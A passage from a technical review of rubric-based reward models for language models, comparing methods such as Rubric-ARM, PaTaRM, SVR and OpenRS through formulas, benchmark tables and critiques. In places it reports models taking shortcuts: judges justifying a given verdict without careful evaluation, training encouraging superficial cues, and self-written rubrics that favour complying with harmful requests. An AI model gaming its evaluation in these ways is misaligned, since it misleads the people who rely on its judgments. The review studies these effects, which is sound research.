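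The judge stays frozen while the writer trains. The writer samples a group of rubrics for each prompt, the judge gives one verdict under each, and a rubric gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. Suppose six out of eight rubrics lead to the correct verdict. The mean reward is 0.75, so the differences from the mean, before GRPO's scaling, are +0.25 for those six and −0.75 for the other two. If all eight rubrics lead to the same verdict, every difference is zero and the writer learns nothing from that pair. The writer sees only the prompt, so the responses affect it only through the reward.

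This reward does not measure whether the criteria are sensible, so a rubric that leads this particular judge to the right answer for a bad reason gets the same reward as a good rubric.

Xu and colleagues train the judge first in each cycle, on the grounds that the writer's updates are noisier. Let p be the probability that the judge is right under a given rubric, and let u_j and u_w be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the judge's and the writer's outputs. For a fixed rubric, the variance of the judge's update is p(1 − p)‖u_j‖². The variance of the writer's update is

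E[p(1 − p)‖u_w‖²] + Var(p·u_w)

where the second term arises because some rubrics work better than others. Their theorem concludes that the writer's variance is the larger of the two, on the assumption that

‖u_w‖ / ‖u_j‖ > √((1 − p) / (1 − p + C·p))

where C is the second term divided by E[p²‖u_w‖²]. However, squaring this inequality, multiplying out the fractions and averaging over rubrics gives exactly the conclusion, so the theorem adds nothing to its assumption. Xu and colleagues consider the assumption mild because the two models write texts of similar length, which should make their gradients similar in size.

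An experiment supports the order more directly. When the writer went first, average accuracy across the ten test sets fell from 74.8 to 72.4 per cent, although four of the scores rose. About 70 per cent of the net loss came from one set, the RewardBench 2 questions about following precise instructions, where accuracy dropped from 41.9 to 24.4 per cent.

The 74.8 per cent compares with 70.1 for the imitation-trained system on the same tests, which again excluded safety. Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the reward in GRPO. For each prompt, the policy produced one baseline response and several others, and the judge used the same rubric to compare each of the others with the baseline in both orders. A response earned 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for losing both. The policy's average score on instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4.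 It reached 52.3 when the reward came from RM-R1, another generative reward model. The two reward models differ in more than their criteria, so this result does not isolate the effect of the rubrics.

### Model-written and human-written rubrics on hard pairs

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the source of the criteria matters when the judge stays the same. They selected 1,147 pairs from existing benchmarks, looking for three kinds of difficulty: complex instructions, a worse response with superficial advantages, and questions on which judge models had reasoned badly. A superficial advantage could be a more confident tone, better formatting or at least 1.5 times the length.

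Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The annotators did not see the responses, so the human-written rubrics are prompt-specific as well. Each model then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with the human-written one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

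| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

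All seven models did better when they wrote their own criteria. The gain was 19 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 1.6 to 6.5 points for the others. Human criteria added another 22 to 28 points. Without a rubric, two models did worse than guessing, which is possible because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the worse response often looks better. Gains on such pairs may not carry over to ordinary ones.

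Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 per cent with four sampled rubrics and 46.8 per cent with 32. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent with only two randomly sampled human criteria, far more than with its own complete rubric.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria, and 54 to 76 per cent of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched items hallucinations, although a criterion the annotators left out may still be valid.

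A missing criterion can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic on whatever rate the response assumes. Using the model's rubric, the judge preferred a response that made up a rate of 3 per cent to one that asked for the rate.

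The gap was widest on safety. Gemini-3-Flash judged 25.3 per cent of the safety pairs correctly with its own criteria and 91.3 per cent with human criteria. The set contains only about 80 safety pairs, but a 66-point difference is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the human rubrics specifying when a response should refuse.

### Good criteria, wrong verdict

The bound from Pitis and colleagues separates mistakes in choosing criteria from mistakes in applying them, and the RubricBench results roughly show the size of each. DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on 42.2 per cent of pairs with its own rubrics and on 15.1 per cent with human ones. The 27.1-point difference is due to its worse criteria. The remaining 15.1 points include mistakes in applying the criteria, debatable labels and any gaps in the human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 26.6 per cent of pairs with human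 rubrics, so the ability to apply criteria evidently varies between models too.

Zhang and colleagues describe several cases in which the judge had a correct rubric and misused it. For a coding question, the rubric's criteria included providing a complete replacement for a function. The judge observed that response B did not provide one, then chose B because it explained the problem better. Another prompt called for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Neither response named one, and the judge chose between them by counting the other items, treating an essential requirement as just one of five.

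Summing the criteria with equal weights builds in the second mistake. Giving essential requirements more weight would help in such cases, but not in the coding case, where the judge found the fault and then disregarded it.

### Lower accuracy on a general benchmark

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that generated rubrics can make a judge less accurate than it is without any. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubrics before judging, its accuracy fell from 57.04 to 50.63 per cent on the five RewardBench 2 domains that have a single correct response, and from 82.39 to 78.01 per cent on the original RewardBench.

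Rubric-ARM's trained judge also scored higher on its own than with the rubric writer it was trained with. The scores were 62.01 and 60.79 per cent on RewardBench 2, and the gap on RewardBench was about 6 points. Yue and colleagues ran all models with a single shared prompt instead of the prompts from the original papers, which may have put Rubric-ARM at a disadvantage.

The results look considerably different when broken down by domain. The last column of the table is the mean of the four domains other than safety, calculated from their figures.

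| Judge | Rubric writer | All five domains | Safety | Precise instructions | Mean without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.04 | 69.62 | 30.00 | 53.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50.63 | 41.14 | 34.67 | 53.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM | 51.57 | 41.14 | 39.44 | 54.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.01 | 53.43 | 41.11 | 57.91 |
| Rubric-ARM | None | 62.01 | 62.29 | 45.00 | 61.95 |
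| Rubric-ARM | Rubric-ARM | 60.79 | 42.69 | 57.33 | 65.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 68.27 | 68.00 | 45.00 | 68.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.69 | 60.86 | 56.67 | 70.64 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone reduce accuracy mainly on safety comparisons. With its own rubrics, Qwen3-8B lost 28 points on safety and less than one point on average elsewhere. Outside safety, Rubric-ARM's rubric writer improved its judge by 3.4 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by 2.3 points with its own rubrics. Every rubric in the table raised accuracy on precise instructions, where the prompt contains most of the criteria. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, its own rubrics also lowered its accuracy outside safety, by 3.3 points.

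Yue and colleagues' results don't contradict those from the papers that introduced the two trained rubric writers, because those papers reported gains on tests without safety questions, while Yue and colleagues found a loss on a benchmark where safety makes up a fifth of the average.

The loss probably occurs because a rubric written from a harmful request describes a helpful answer to it. If someone asks for instructions to do something dangerous, criteria such as completeness and clear steps favour the response that complies over the one that refuses. *OpenRubrics* could encourage this, because it instructs GPT-4.1-mini to treat every direct command in the prompt as a hard rule. Neither paper tested this explanation, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that human annotators wrote criteria for refusal and models mostly did not.

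### What the rubrics got wrong

To find out why the rubrics failed, Yue and colleagues sampled 200 wrong verdicts per domain from Qwen3-8B using its own rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sorted them using an existing classification of rubric failures. The most common categories were missing criteria (34.2 per cent) and misaligned or overly rigid criteria (24.1 per cent). These problems occurred most often in the factuality, focus and safety domains. In mathematics and precise instructions, many of the errors had little to do with the rubric. For example, the rubric might include checking the answer, but the judge would fail to check it correctly.

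Yue and colleagues conclude that bad rubrics arise mainly because the rubric writer never sees the responses. It cannot identify which difference will decide the comparison, so it omits that difference or lists superficial requirements. The researchers also told the judge to treat the rubric as merely an AI-generated reference, but bad rubrics still misled it.

The counts are weaker evidence for this diagnosis than they may appear. Anyone who knows which response was better can name a criterion that favours it, so "missing criteria" is an easy label to apply. The sample contains only wrong verdicts, and the rubrics behind correct verdicts may have had just as many gaps. Qwen3-8B was also wrong about 43 per cent of the time without a rubric, so some of the errors would probably have occurred anyway.

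The human rubrics in RubricBench are a stronger objection. The people who wrote them did not see the responses either, yet judges using these rubrics were right on up to 85 per cent of very difficult pairs. Reviewers spot-checked some of the rubrics against other model responses, so the process was not entirely blind. Still, a person who reads only the prompt can evidently anticipate many of the important differences between responses.

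The writer's skill also matters when a model writes the rubrics. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics for Qwen3-8B, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 57.01 per cent, about 6 points higher than with Qwen3-8B's own rubrics, even though DeepSeek-V4-Flash had no more access to the responses. However, its rubrics only brought the judge's accuracy back to its level without a rubric.

The difficulty of the pairs probably explains much of the remaining disagreement between the two benchmarks. On RubricBench, judges without a rubric scored between 39 and 57 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Even mediocre criteria can help there if they make the judge rely less on length and formatting. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 57 per cent without a rubric, where guessing would score 25. Its verdicts already had a fairly good basis, so a poor rubric could make them worse.

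### Choosing criteria that separate close responses

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead argues that models write criteria that describe a good response, such as clarity and completeness, but two close competitors often meet these equally well. A useful criterion has to distinguish between the two responses, for instance by requiring a particular safety warning.

Their method, SVR, does not write a new rubric for each prompt. It builds a bank of criteria by asking a language model what distinguishes the better response from the worse one in thousands of labelled pairs. A small neural network then reads a new prompt and selects criteria from the bank, without seeing the responses. The score for a comparison is

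F(x, y_a, y_b) = Σ_i α_i(x)·w_i·z_i(x, y_a, y_b)

Here α_i(x) is the relevance of criterion i to the prompt, and the relevances sum to 1 across the bank. The weight w_i is the criterion's general importance, which is the same for all prompts. The judge supplies z_i, which starts at 1 if only response a meets the criterion and at −1 if only response b does. The judge also picks the better response on that criterion, which adds 0.25 to z_i if it is a and subtracts 0.25 if it is b. Response a wins if F is positive.

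For the blue-sky answers, suppose accuracy has a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 2, and keeping to the word limit has a relevance of 0.4 and a weight of 1. Answer A wins on accuracy, which contributes 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Answer B wins on length, which contributes 0.4 × 1 × (−1.25) = −0.5. The total is 1.0, so A wins overall.

SVR learns the relevances and weights from labelled pairs by minimising log(1 + e^(−F)) plus a small penalty for selecting near-duplicate criteria. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with F in place of the difference between two scores. After each round of training, SVR collects the pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. A language model writes new responses that are plausible but worse than the preferred ones, and SVR derives new criteria from these difficult cases. It then removes criteria that are redundant or rarely useful. The name comes from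 support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on RubricBench. Except for Skywork's, all the results below use GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Source of the criteria | Overall accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| The judge itself | 59.0 | 48.8 |
| Rubric-ARM's writer | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| SVR | 82.8 | 83.8 |
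| Human annotators | 83.1 | 92.5 |
| Skywork (scalar model) | 61.0 | 77.5 |

SVR came within 0.3 points of the human rubrics overall, but not on safety. The judge's own rubrics again improved overall accuracy but reduced it on safety. Rubric-ARM's rubric writer made the judge less accurate than it was with no criteria, so training a writer to help one judge on one set of data does not ensure that its rubrics will work elsewhere. Writing its own criteria lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the strongest judge without a rubric, from 61.1 to 60.3 per cent.

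The scalar model has only 8 billion parameters and writes no text, yet it beat every judge that used its own rubrics, including GPT-5.4. On these pairs, written criteria gave judges an advantage over a scalar model only when the criteria came from people or from a method that had learned which criteria distinguish better responses from worse ones.

SVR's result needs some caution because Sun and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets from which Zhang and colleagues drew the pairs in RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the test sets, so SVR did not simply memorise the answers. It may still have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to prefer, which would help less on data labelled by other people. Not all the other methods in the table had the same opportunity to learn these preferences.

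Part of the improvement may also come from the scoring, since SVR applies learned weights and has the judge compare the responses on each criterion. A plain checklist cannot separate two responses that meet every item. In one RubricBench example, two pieces of advice about hydration both satisfied the whole human rubric, and the judge chose between them for a reason that was not in it. SVR still chooses its criteria from the prompt, but its formula lets two responses that pass the same criterion differ by 0.25 in either direction, so the judge can record that one meets it better than the other.

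## Criteria for a single response

A rubric written from the prompt alone can miss a problem that is obvious from the response. In the RubricBench question about savings over 30 years, the model-written rubric did not cover the possibility that a response would make up an interest rate. A reward model that had read the response could have added a criterion about invented figures. The main advantage of a response-specific rubric, R(x,y), is that it can cover such problems.

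The drawback is that a single response doesn't show which of its features matter. A criterion could be about its length, tone, examples or the order of its points. A second response narrows the choice, because a criterion on which the two responses are equal, like vocabulary in the blue-sky example, cannot affect the verdict.

Training is also harder because teaching a model to score single responses normally requires absolute ratings, such as 7 out of 10, sometimes for each criterion. Jian and colleagues describe such ratings as costly and noisy, whereas preference pairs are readily available. Their system, PaTaRM, learns from preference pairs but evaluates one response at a time, writing criteria for it and scoring it.

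### How PaTaRM writes its criteria

PaTaRM starts with a short fixed rubric for each type of task. The only criterion for chat is usefulness, and the criteria for mathematics and code are correctness and logic. The safety rubric rewards refusing harmful requests and answering legitimate ones. The reward model then adds one to three criteria of its own. Its instructions are to cover what the fixed rubric leaves out and to give the added criteria less weight.

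Jian and colleagues describe the added criteria as tailored to the prompt, but they write the rubric as a function of both the prompt and the response. The prompt templates in their appendix give the model the user's request and the response together, and the model then writes its criteria, evaluation and score in one output. However, the instructions ask only for criteria that suit the task, so the model could often write the same ones without the response.

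In one example, a user asks for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. The preferred response explains how to soak it in a bag of vinegar, and the rejected one recommends scrubbing it with a brush. PaTaRM judged them separately:

| Criterion | Vinegar | Brush |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (fixed) | 9 | 6 |
| Simplicity and accessibility | 8 | 7 |
| Safety and precautions | 7 | 2 |
| Comprehensiveness | Not used | 4 |
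| Final score | 8.3 | 4.8 |

The model wrote the comprehensiveness criterion only for the brush answer. To earn top marks, the answer needed several methods and maintenance tips, even though the user wanted one very easy method. The criterion matches the answer's weakness more closely than it matches the user's request. This made little difference here because the vinegar answer scored higher on every shared criterion, but it shows how a model could choose criteria that confirm its initial judgment. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train the explanations to reflect how the model reaches its scores.

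The weights also varied between the two answers. PaTaRM has no formula for combining the marks, so the model sets the final score itself. If the added criteria shared the remaining weight equally, usefulness made up about half of the vinegar answer's score but only a quarter to a third of the brush answer's.

### Learning from pairs without ratings

For each labelled pair, PaTaRM judges the preferred response several times and the rejected response several times. Each judgment can have different criteria and a different score. Let s_i^c be the score from the i-th judgment of the preferred (chosen) response, s_j^r the score from the j-th judgment of the rejected one, and s̄^c and s̄^r the two average scores. The rewards are

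Reward for judgment i of the chosen response = f(s_i^c − s̄^r) if s_i^c > s̄^r, and 0 otherwise

Reward for judgment j of the rejected response = f(s̄^c − s_j^r) if s_j^r < s̄^c, and 0 otherwise

A judgment earns a reward if its score falls on the correct side of the other response's average score. In the graded version, f is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. The model also loses 0.5 for wrongly formatted output and 1 for an invalid score.

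Suppose the model judges each response four times:

| Response | Scores | Average | Margins | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8, 7, 5, 8 | 7 | 2.5, 1.5, −0.5, 2.5 | 1.4, 1.2, 0, 1.4 |
| Rejected | 6, 5, 7, 4 | 5.5 | 1, 2, 0, 3 | 1.2, 1.2, 0, 1.4 |

The chosen response's score of 5 receives no reward because it is below 5.5. The rejected response's score of 7 receives no reward because it equals the chosen response's average. If the four judgments of the chosen response form one GRPO group, their mean reward is 1.0, and they differ from it by +0.4, +0.2, −1.0 and +0.4 before scaling. The update therefore mainly makes the judgment that gave a 5 less likely, including the criteria that led to it.

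The model judges each response without the other in its input, so the contrast between the two affects it only through the reward. Over many pairs, it can learn which kinds of criteria tend to separate good responses from bad ones. After training, it needs only one response at a time.

Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this reward depends only on differences between scores, so it does not determine what a particular score means. Only the limits of the scale and the written descriptions of each score band, such as 8 to 10 for a response that fully answers the question, constrain the scores themselves. Jian and colleagues tracked the average scores of the same RewardBench responses over 160 training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 7.77 to 6.66 for preferred responses and from 4.54 to 2.04 for rejected ones. They point out that the model did not widen the gap by giving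 higher scores. But because the scores drifted, a PaTaRM score of 7 should not be read as an absolute rating.

They also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any positive margin, and the smaller model's performance collapsed late in training. They argue that giving full reward for a tiny margin encourages the model to rely on shortcuts. But the graded version also gives 1.2 for a tiny margin, so the incentives look similar. The scaling in standard GRPO may explain why the results differed so much. Once every judgment is on the correct side, a constant reward gives the model no signal. Graded rewards of 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 have a standard deviation of 0.1, so scaling turns them into −1, −1, +1 and +1, which keeps pushing the model towards larger margins.

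In another test, Jian and colleagues reversed half of the preference labels at random. The accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model and of a generative model trained to compare pairs fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped at first and then recovered. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which response is better, so PaTaRM cannot have learned preferences from them. The result shows that PaTaRM's kind of training is less likely to destroy abilities the model already had.

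### Comparison with Bradley–Terry models

Jian and colleagues built PaTaRM from two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's evaluations of about 17,800 pairs. They then used reinforcement learning on about 20,900 pairs of intermediate difficulty, which another model had judged correctly in one to six of eight attempts. Imitation alone lowered the smaller model's score on RM-Bench from 71.0 to 66.4, so its improvement on that benchmark came from reinforcement learning.

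They also trained Bradley–Terry models from the same base models on the same data. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 62.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 64.9 |
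| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 56.2 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 73.0 |

PaTaRM was 2 to 3 points worse on RewardBench but 8 to 9 points better on RM-Bench. Most of its advantage on RM-Bench came from the hard setting, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The Bradley–Terry models did worse there than the untrained models, presumably because they had learned to associate elaborate style with quality.

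The comparison doesn't show that adaptive criteria caused the improvement. The untrained models, whose prompt used a fixed list of factors like helpfulness and accuracy, also beat the Bradley–Terry models in the hard setting. Writing an explanation before giving a score may therefore account for part of PaTaRM's advantage.

Jian and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses. The table shows win rates against GPT-4.1-nano on AlpacaEval and results on InfoBench, which breaks each instruction into separate requirements.

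| Selection by | GPT-4o-mini: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini: InfoBench | Qwen3-4B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B: InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 57.9 | 88.6 | 14.2 | 84.1 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 59.9 | 89.4 | 14.7 | 84.2 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 59.9 | 89.9 | 20.0 | 87.1 |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 60.3 | 89.6 | 15.7 | 85.8 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 61.2 | 90.6 | 20.3 | 87.8 |

PaTaRM did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which also included IFEval and another test of chat responses, MT-Bench. The differences were about a point or less when GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, and several points on most tests when the weaker Qwen3-4B wrote them. Since the base models and training data were the same, this is the fairest evidence that PaTaRM is no worse at selecting responses in practice, despite its lower score on RewardBench.

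The evidence from policy training is less clear. Jian and colleagues used the smaller PaTaRM as the reward model to train four policies with GRPO, and compared it with a Skywork scalar model. The table shows each policy's average on IFEval and its overall score on InfoBench.

| Policy | IFEval: before | Skywork | PaTaRM | InfoBench: before | Skywork | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
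| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.5 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM produced the better policy every time, but the comparison may have put the Skywork model at a disadvantage. Skywork comes from the Llama family, while PaTaRM and the policies all belong to the Qwen family, and Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch between the base models of the reward model and the policy can spoil training. Skywork was also trained on different data. A policy trained with the matched Bradley–Terry model would have been a better control.

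PaTaRM also had a fixed rubric for this task, with one criterion for including everything the prompt requires and another for following its restrictions. IFEval and InfoBench measure much the same things, so some of the gain may come from those two fixed criteria, which Skywork didn't receive.

Writing the evaluations slows training. In one comparison, each step took 25 per cent longer with the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM than with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, and 39 per cent longer with the 14-billion-parameter version.

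### What the generated criteria add

To separate the two parts of the rubric, Jian and colleagues trained versions of PaTaRM with only the fixed criteria, only the generated ones, or both. They measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Rubric | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only | 92.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 87.2 | 80.4 |
| Generated only | 88.6 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 81.2 |
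| Both | 90.8 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 81.4 |

On average, the combined rubric scores only 1.0 point higher than the fixed criteria and 0.2 higher than the generated ones. Four runs of the finished 8-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.31, so a 0.2-point lead is negligible. The combined rubric scores between the other two in every category, and its average is highest because it avoids the weak points of both.

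Generated criteria were better on difficult chat questions and safety, while fixed criteria were better on ordinary chat and reasoning. The safety result is surprising because, in experiments by Yue and colleagues, rubrics that models wrote from the prompt alone made safety judgments much less accurate. Reading the response may help, since a model that sees dangerous instructions there can write a criterion about harm, even if it would have asked only for completeness after reading the request alone. But the training also differed, and neither group tested this explanation.

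All three averages are the highest scores reached during training, which Jian and colleagues chose because the versions with only one kind of criteria were unstable. The version with only fixed criteria peaked early, which they interpret as a sign that it was relying on superficial features. The version with only generated criteria declined as training continued. Peak scores hide this instability, so the combined rubric's practical advantage may be larger than 0.2 or 1.0 points. But a developer with a separate set of labelled pairs could stop training near the peak and avoid most of the decline. Without the later scores, we can't tell how much the combined rubric's stability helps in practice.

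The experiment also leaves out the tests on which PaTaRM did best. Jian and colleagues compared the three rubrics only on RewardBench, where even the finished PaTaRM scores lower than a Bradley–Terry model. The generated criteria might explain the large lead on RM-Bench or the better policies, but a version with only fixed criteria might have done as well.

### Models that accept one response or several

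Some reward models can judge a single response or compare several, and OpenRS also has a pointwise variant. DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu and colleagues, uses the same procedure for any number of responses. Given a prompt x and responses y_1, …, y_n, it generates

principles p_1, …, p_m from (x, y_1, …, y_n)

a critique from (x, y_1, …, y_n, p_1, …, p_m)

and the critique includes a score from 1 to 10 for each response. One model does both steps, so reinforcement learning can improve the principles and the critique together.

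DeepSeek-GRM's training reward depends on the number of responses. With two or more, the reward is 1 if the best response scores higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. If the first of two responses is better, scores of 6 and 5 earn the same reward as scores of 9 and 2, while a tie earns −1. With one response, the score has to match a known rating exactly. If that rating is 8, scores of 7 and 1 are penalized equally. DeepSeek-GRM therefore needs absolute ratings to learn from single responses. PaTaRM avoids this need by judging both members of a pair separately.

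Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues trained the model on examples of its own output that had led to correct scores. For some examples, they indicated in advance which response was best. The model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, evidently because it could justify the given verdict without evaluating the responses carefully.

Writing principles raised the finished model's average accuracy across four sets of test questions from 67.5 to 69.9 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model with the same base and compatible training data scored 68.6, so DeepSeek-GRM outscored it only when using principles. With them, DeepSeek-GRM led the Bradley–Terry model by 11 points on RMB, one of the benchmarks, but trailed it by 7 points on questions where one response is objectively correct. All four sets involve choosing among several responses, so we can't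 tell from these results how much the principles help when the model sees only one.

Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated runs help because different principles offer different perspectives on the responses. Their figures give little support to that explanation, since the advantage of writing principles barely grew, from 2.4 points in a single run to 2.6 points after adding up the scores from eight runs. The most accurate version, at 72.8 per cent, used a second reward model to rate 32 runs and counted only the best half. The second model is scalar, so it gives a number without explaining why one set of principles rated higher than another.

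R3, by contrast, does not have to write its own criteria. Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, define it as a function

f(t, i, a, r) = (e, s)

where t is the task instruction, i the particular input, a one or two responses, and r the rubric. The output is an explanation e and a judgment s, which can be a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or simply true or false. A user can change the criteria by editing r, without retraining the model. Whoever supplies the rubric decides whether it depends on nothing, the prompt or the responses.

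To teach the model to follow many rubrics, Anugraha and colleagues drew about 20,000 examples from 45 public datasets. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an explanation and a judgment for each one. The researchers kept about 14,000 examples where the judgment was correct. From these, they also made a smaller set of about 4,000 by removing examples that a small model always got right.

Most of the datasets had no rubrics, so Anugraha and colleagues added them. For pairs and true-or-false judgments, they used templates with varied wording to discourage the model from memorising it. For single responses, they reused existing rubrics or had GPT-4.1 mini write new ones for the task. The difference makes sense because a model needs to know what each number means to score a response from 1 to 5, but it can choose between two responses under fairly general instructions.

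R3 separates the two steps in the analysis by Pitis and colleagues, so the user chooses the criteria and the model applies them. The user can easily give R3 the same rubric for every response to a prompt, but still has to find a good one.

### When PaTaRM sees both responses

Jian and colleagues also ran PaTaRM in a pairwise format, where it reads both responses, writes one set of criteria for them and picks the better response. Accuracy rose in all four comparisons:

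| Model | RewardBench, one response | RewardBench, both | RM-Bench, one response | RM-Bench, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2 | 89.7 | 80.3 | 82.8 |

On RewardBench, this was enough to put the smaller model 0.7 points ahead of its Bradley–Terry counterpart and bring the larger one within 0.2 points of its own. On RM-Bench, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 66.4 to 74.5 per cent on chat but fell from 88.1 to 85.4 per cent on safety. The larger model also improved on chat and got worse on safety. Seeing a second response may be less useful on safety questions, where a response can often be judged against a clear standard, such as whether it helps with a crime.

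In an earlier version of the paper, Jian and colleagues gave two reasons for the weaker results with single responses. The model may write different criteria for two responses to the same prompt, which adds noise, and it has no direct comparison to draw on. Results from that version suggest that the second reason matters more. They trained separate models for single responses and for pairs, again with different rubrics, and tested them on RewardBench:

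| Rubric | One response | Both responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only | 78.6 | 86.3 | 7.7 |
| Generated only | 80.2 | 84.9 | 4.7 |
| Both | 80.3 | 86.2 | 5.9 |

A fixed rubric is the same for both responses in either format, so inconsistent criteria cannot explain the 7.7-point difference in the first row. Seeing both responses must have helped the model apply the criteria, not just write them. These results come from one model size, and the last row contains an error, because its four category scores for pairs average 87.8, not the reported 86.2. Without the correct average, it is unclear whether adding generated criteria to the fixed ones helped in the pairwise format or made no difference.

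The showerhead example shows how a comparison can change the scores. When PaTaRM scored the vinegar answer alone, it gave 7 for safety, because the answer warned about damage to some materials but didn't mention gloves or ventilation. When it scored the same answer alongside the brush answer, which had no warnings, it gave 10. The brush answer got 2 both times. On its own, the vinegar answer lost marks for omitting precautions that the model supplied and neither answer included.

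## Criteria written for one pair of responses

Reading two responses together can change the scores a reward model gives them, as in the showerhead example. With a pair-specific rubric, R(x, y_a, y_b), the criteria themselves also come from the comparison. The rationale is that a preference between two responses depends on how they differ, and a reward model can identify those differences only after reading both.

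### What decides a comparison

If a judge scores two responses under the same weighted criteria, the difference between their totals is

S(x, y_a) − S(x, y_b) = Σ_j w_j·(c_j(x, y_a) − c_j(x, y_b)) / Σ_j w_j

A criterion on which the responses are equal adds nothing to this sum. Suppose a rubric written from the prompt has eight equally weighted criteria, and the responses differ on only one. That criterion should decide the comparison. But if the judge mistakenly favours the worse response on two of the other seven, the worse response wins. The rubric also misses any important difference that none of its criteria covers. A model that reads both responses before writing the criteria can leave out the seven and add whatever is missing.

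The problem is probably greatest during training. The responses in a GRPO group all come from the same policy, so they resemble one another more than the two responses in a benchmark pair do, and they are more likely to tie under general criteria.

Still, RubricBench's annotators evidently anticipated many of these differences from the prompt alone. Models, however, seem better at spotting an important difference than at predicting one.

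A rubric built from differences also misses faults that both responses share. If two answers to the savings question both invent an interest rate of 3 per cent, the rubric won't cover the error, and one of the answers will still win. This is less of a drawback in GRPO, because there pointwise scoring doesn't penalize a fault common to every response either.

### How OpenRS compares two responses

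Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, describe OpenRS, a reward system developed at Alibaba. The judge is an ordinary language model that they did not train for the task. It works in two stages, which they write as

Δ = f_diff(x, y_a, y_b)

R = f_adapt(M, x, y_a, y_b, Δ)

Here Δ is a list of differences in meaning between the responses, and R is the rubric for this pair. M is a meta-rubric, a fixed set of principles such as accuracy and relevance. Jia and colleagues improved M by automated search.

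In practice, one prompt takes the judge through the whole procedure:

1. It analyses the question and the user's intent.
2. It states limits that no answer may break, covering safety, explicit instructions and key facts.
3. It lists one to five decisive differences between the responses and labels each as a veto, core, important or a highlight. The prompt tells it to compare the responses directly instead of first imagining a good answer.
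4. It writes criteria for the question, based on those differences and the meta-rubric.
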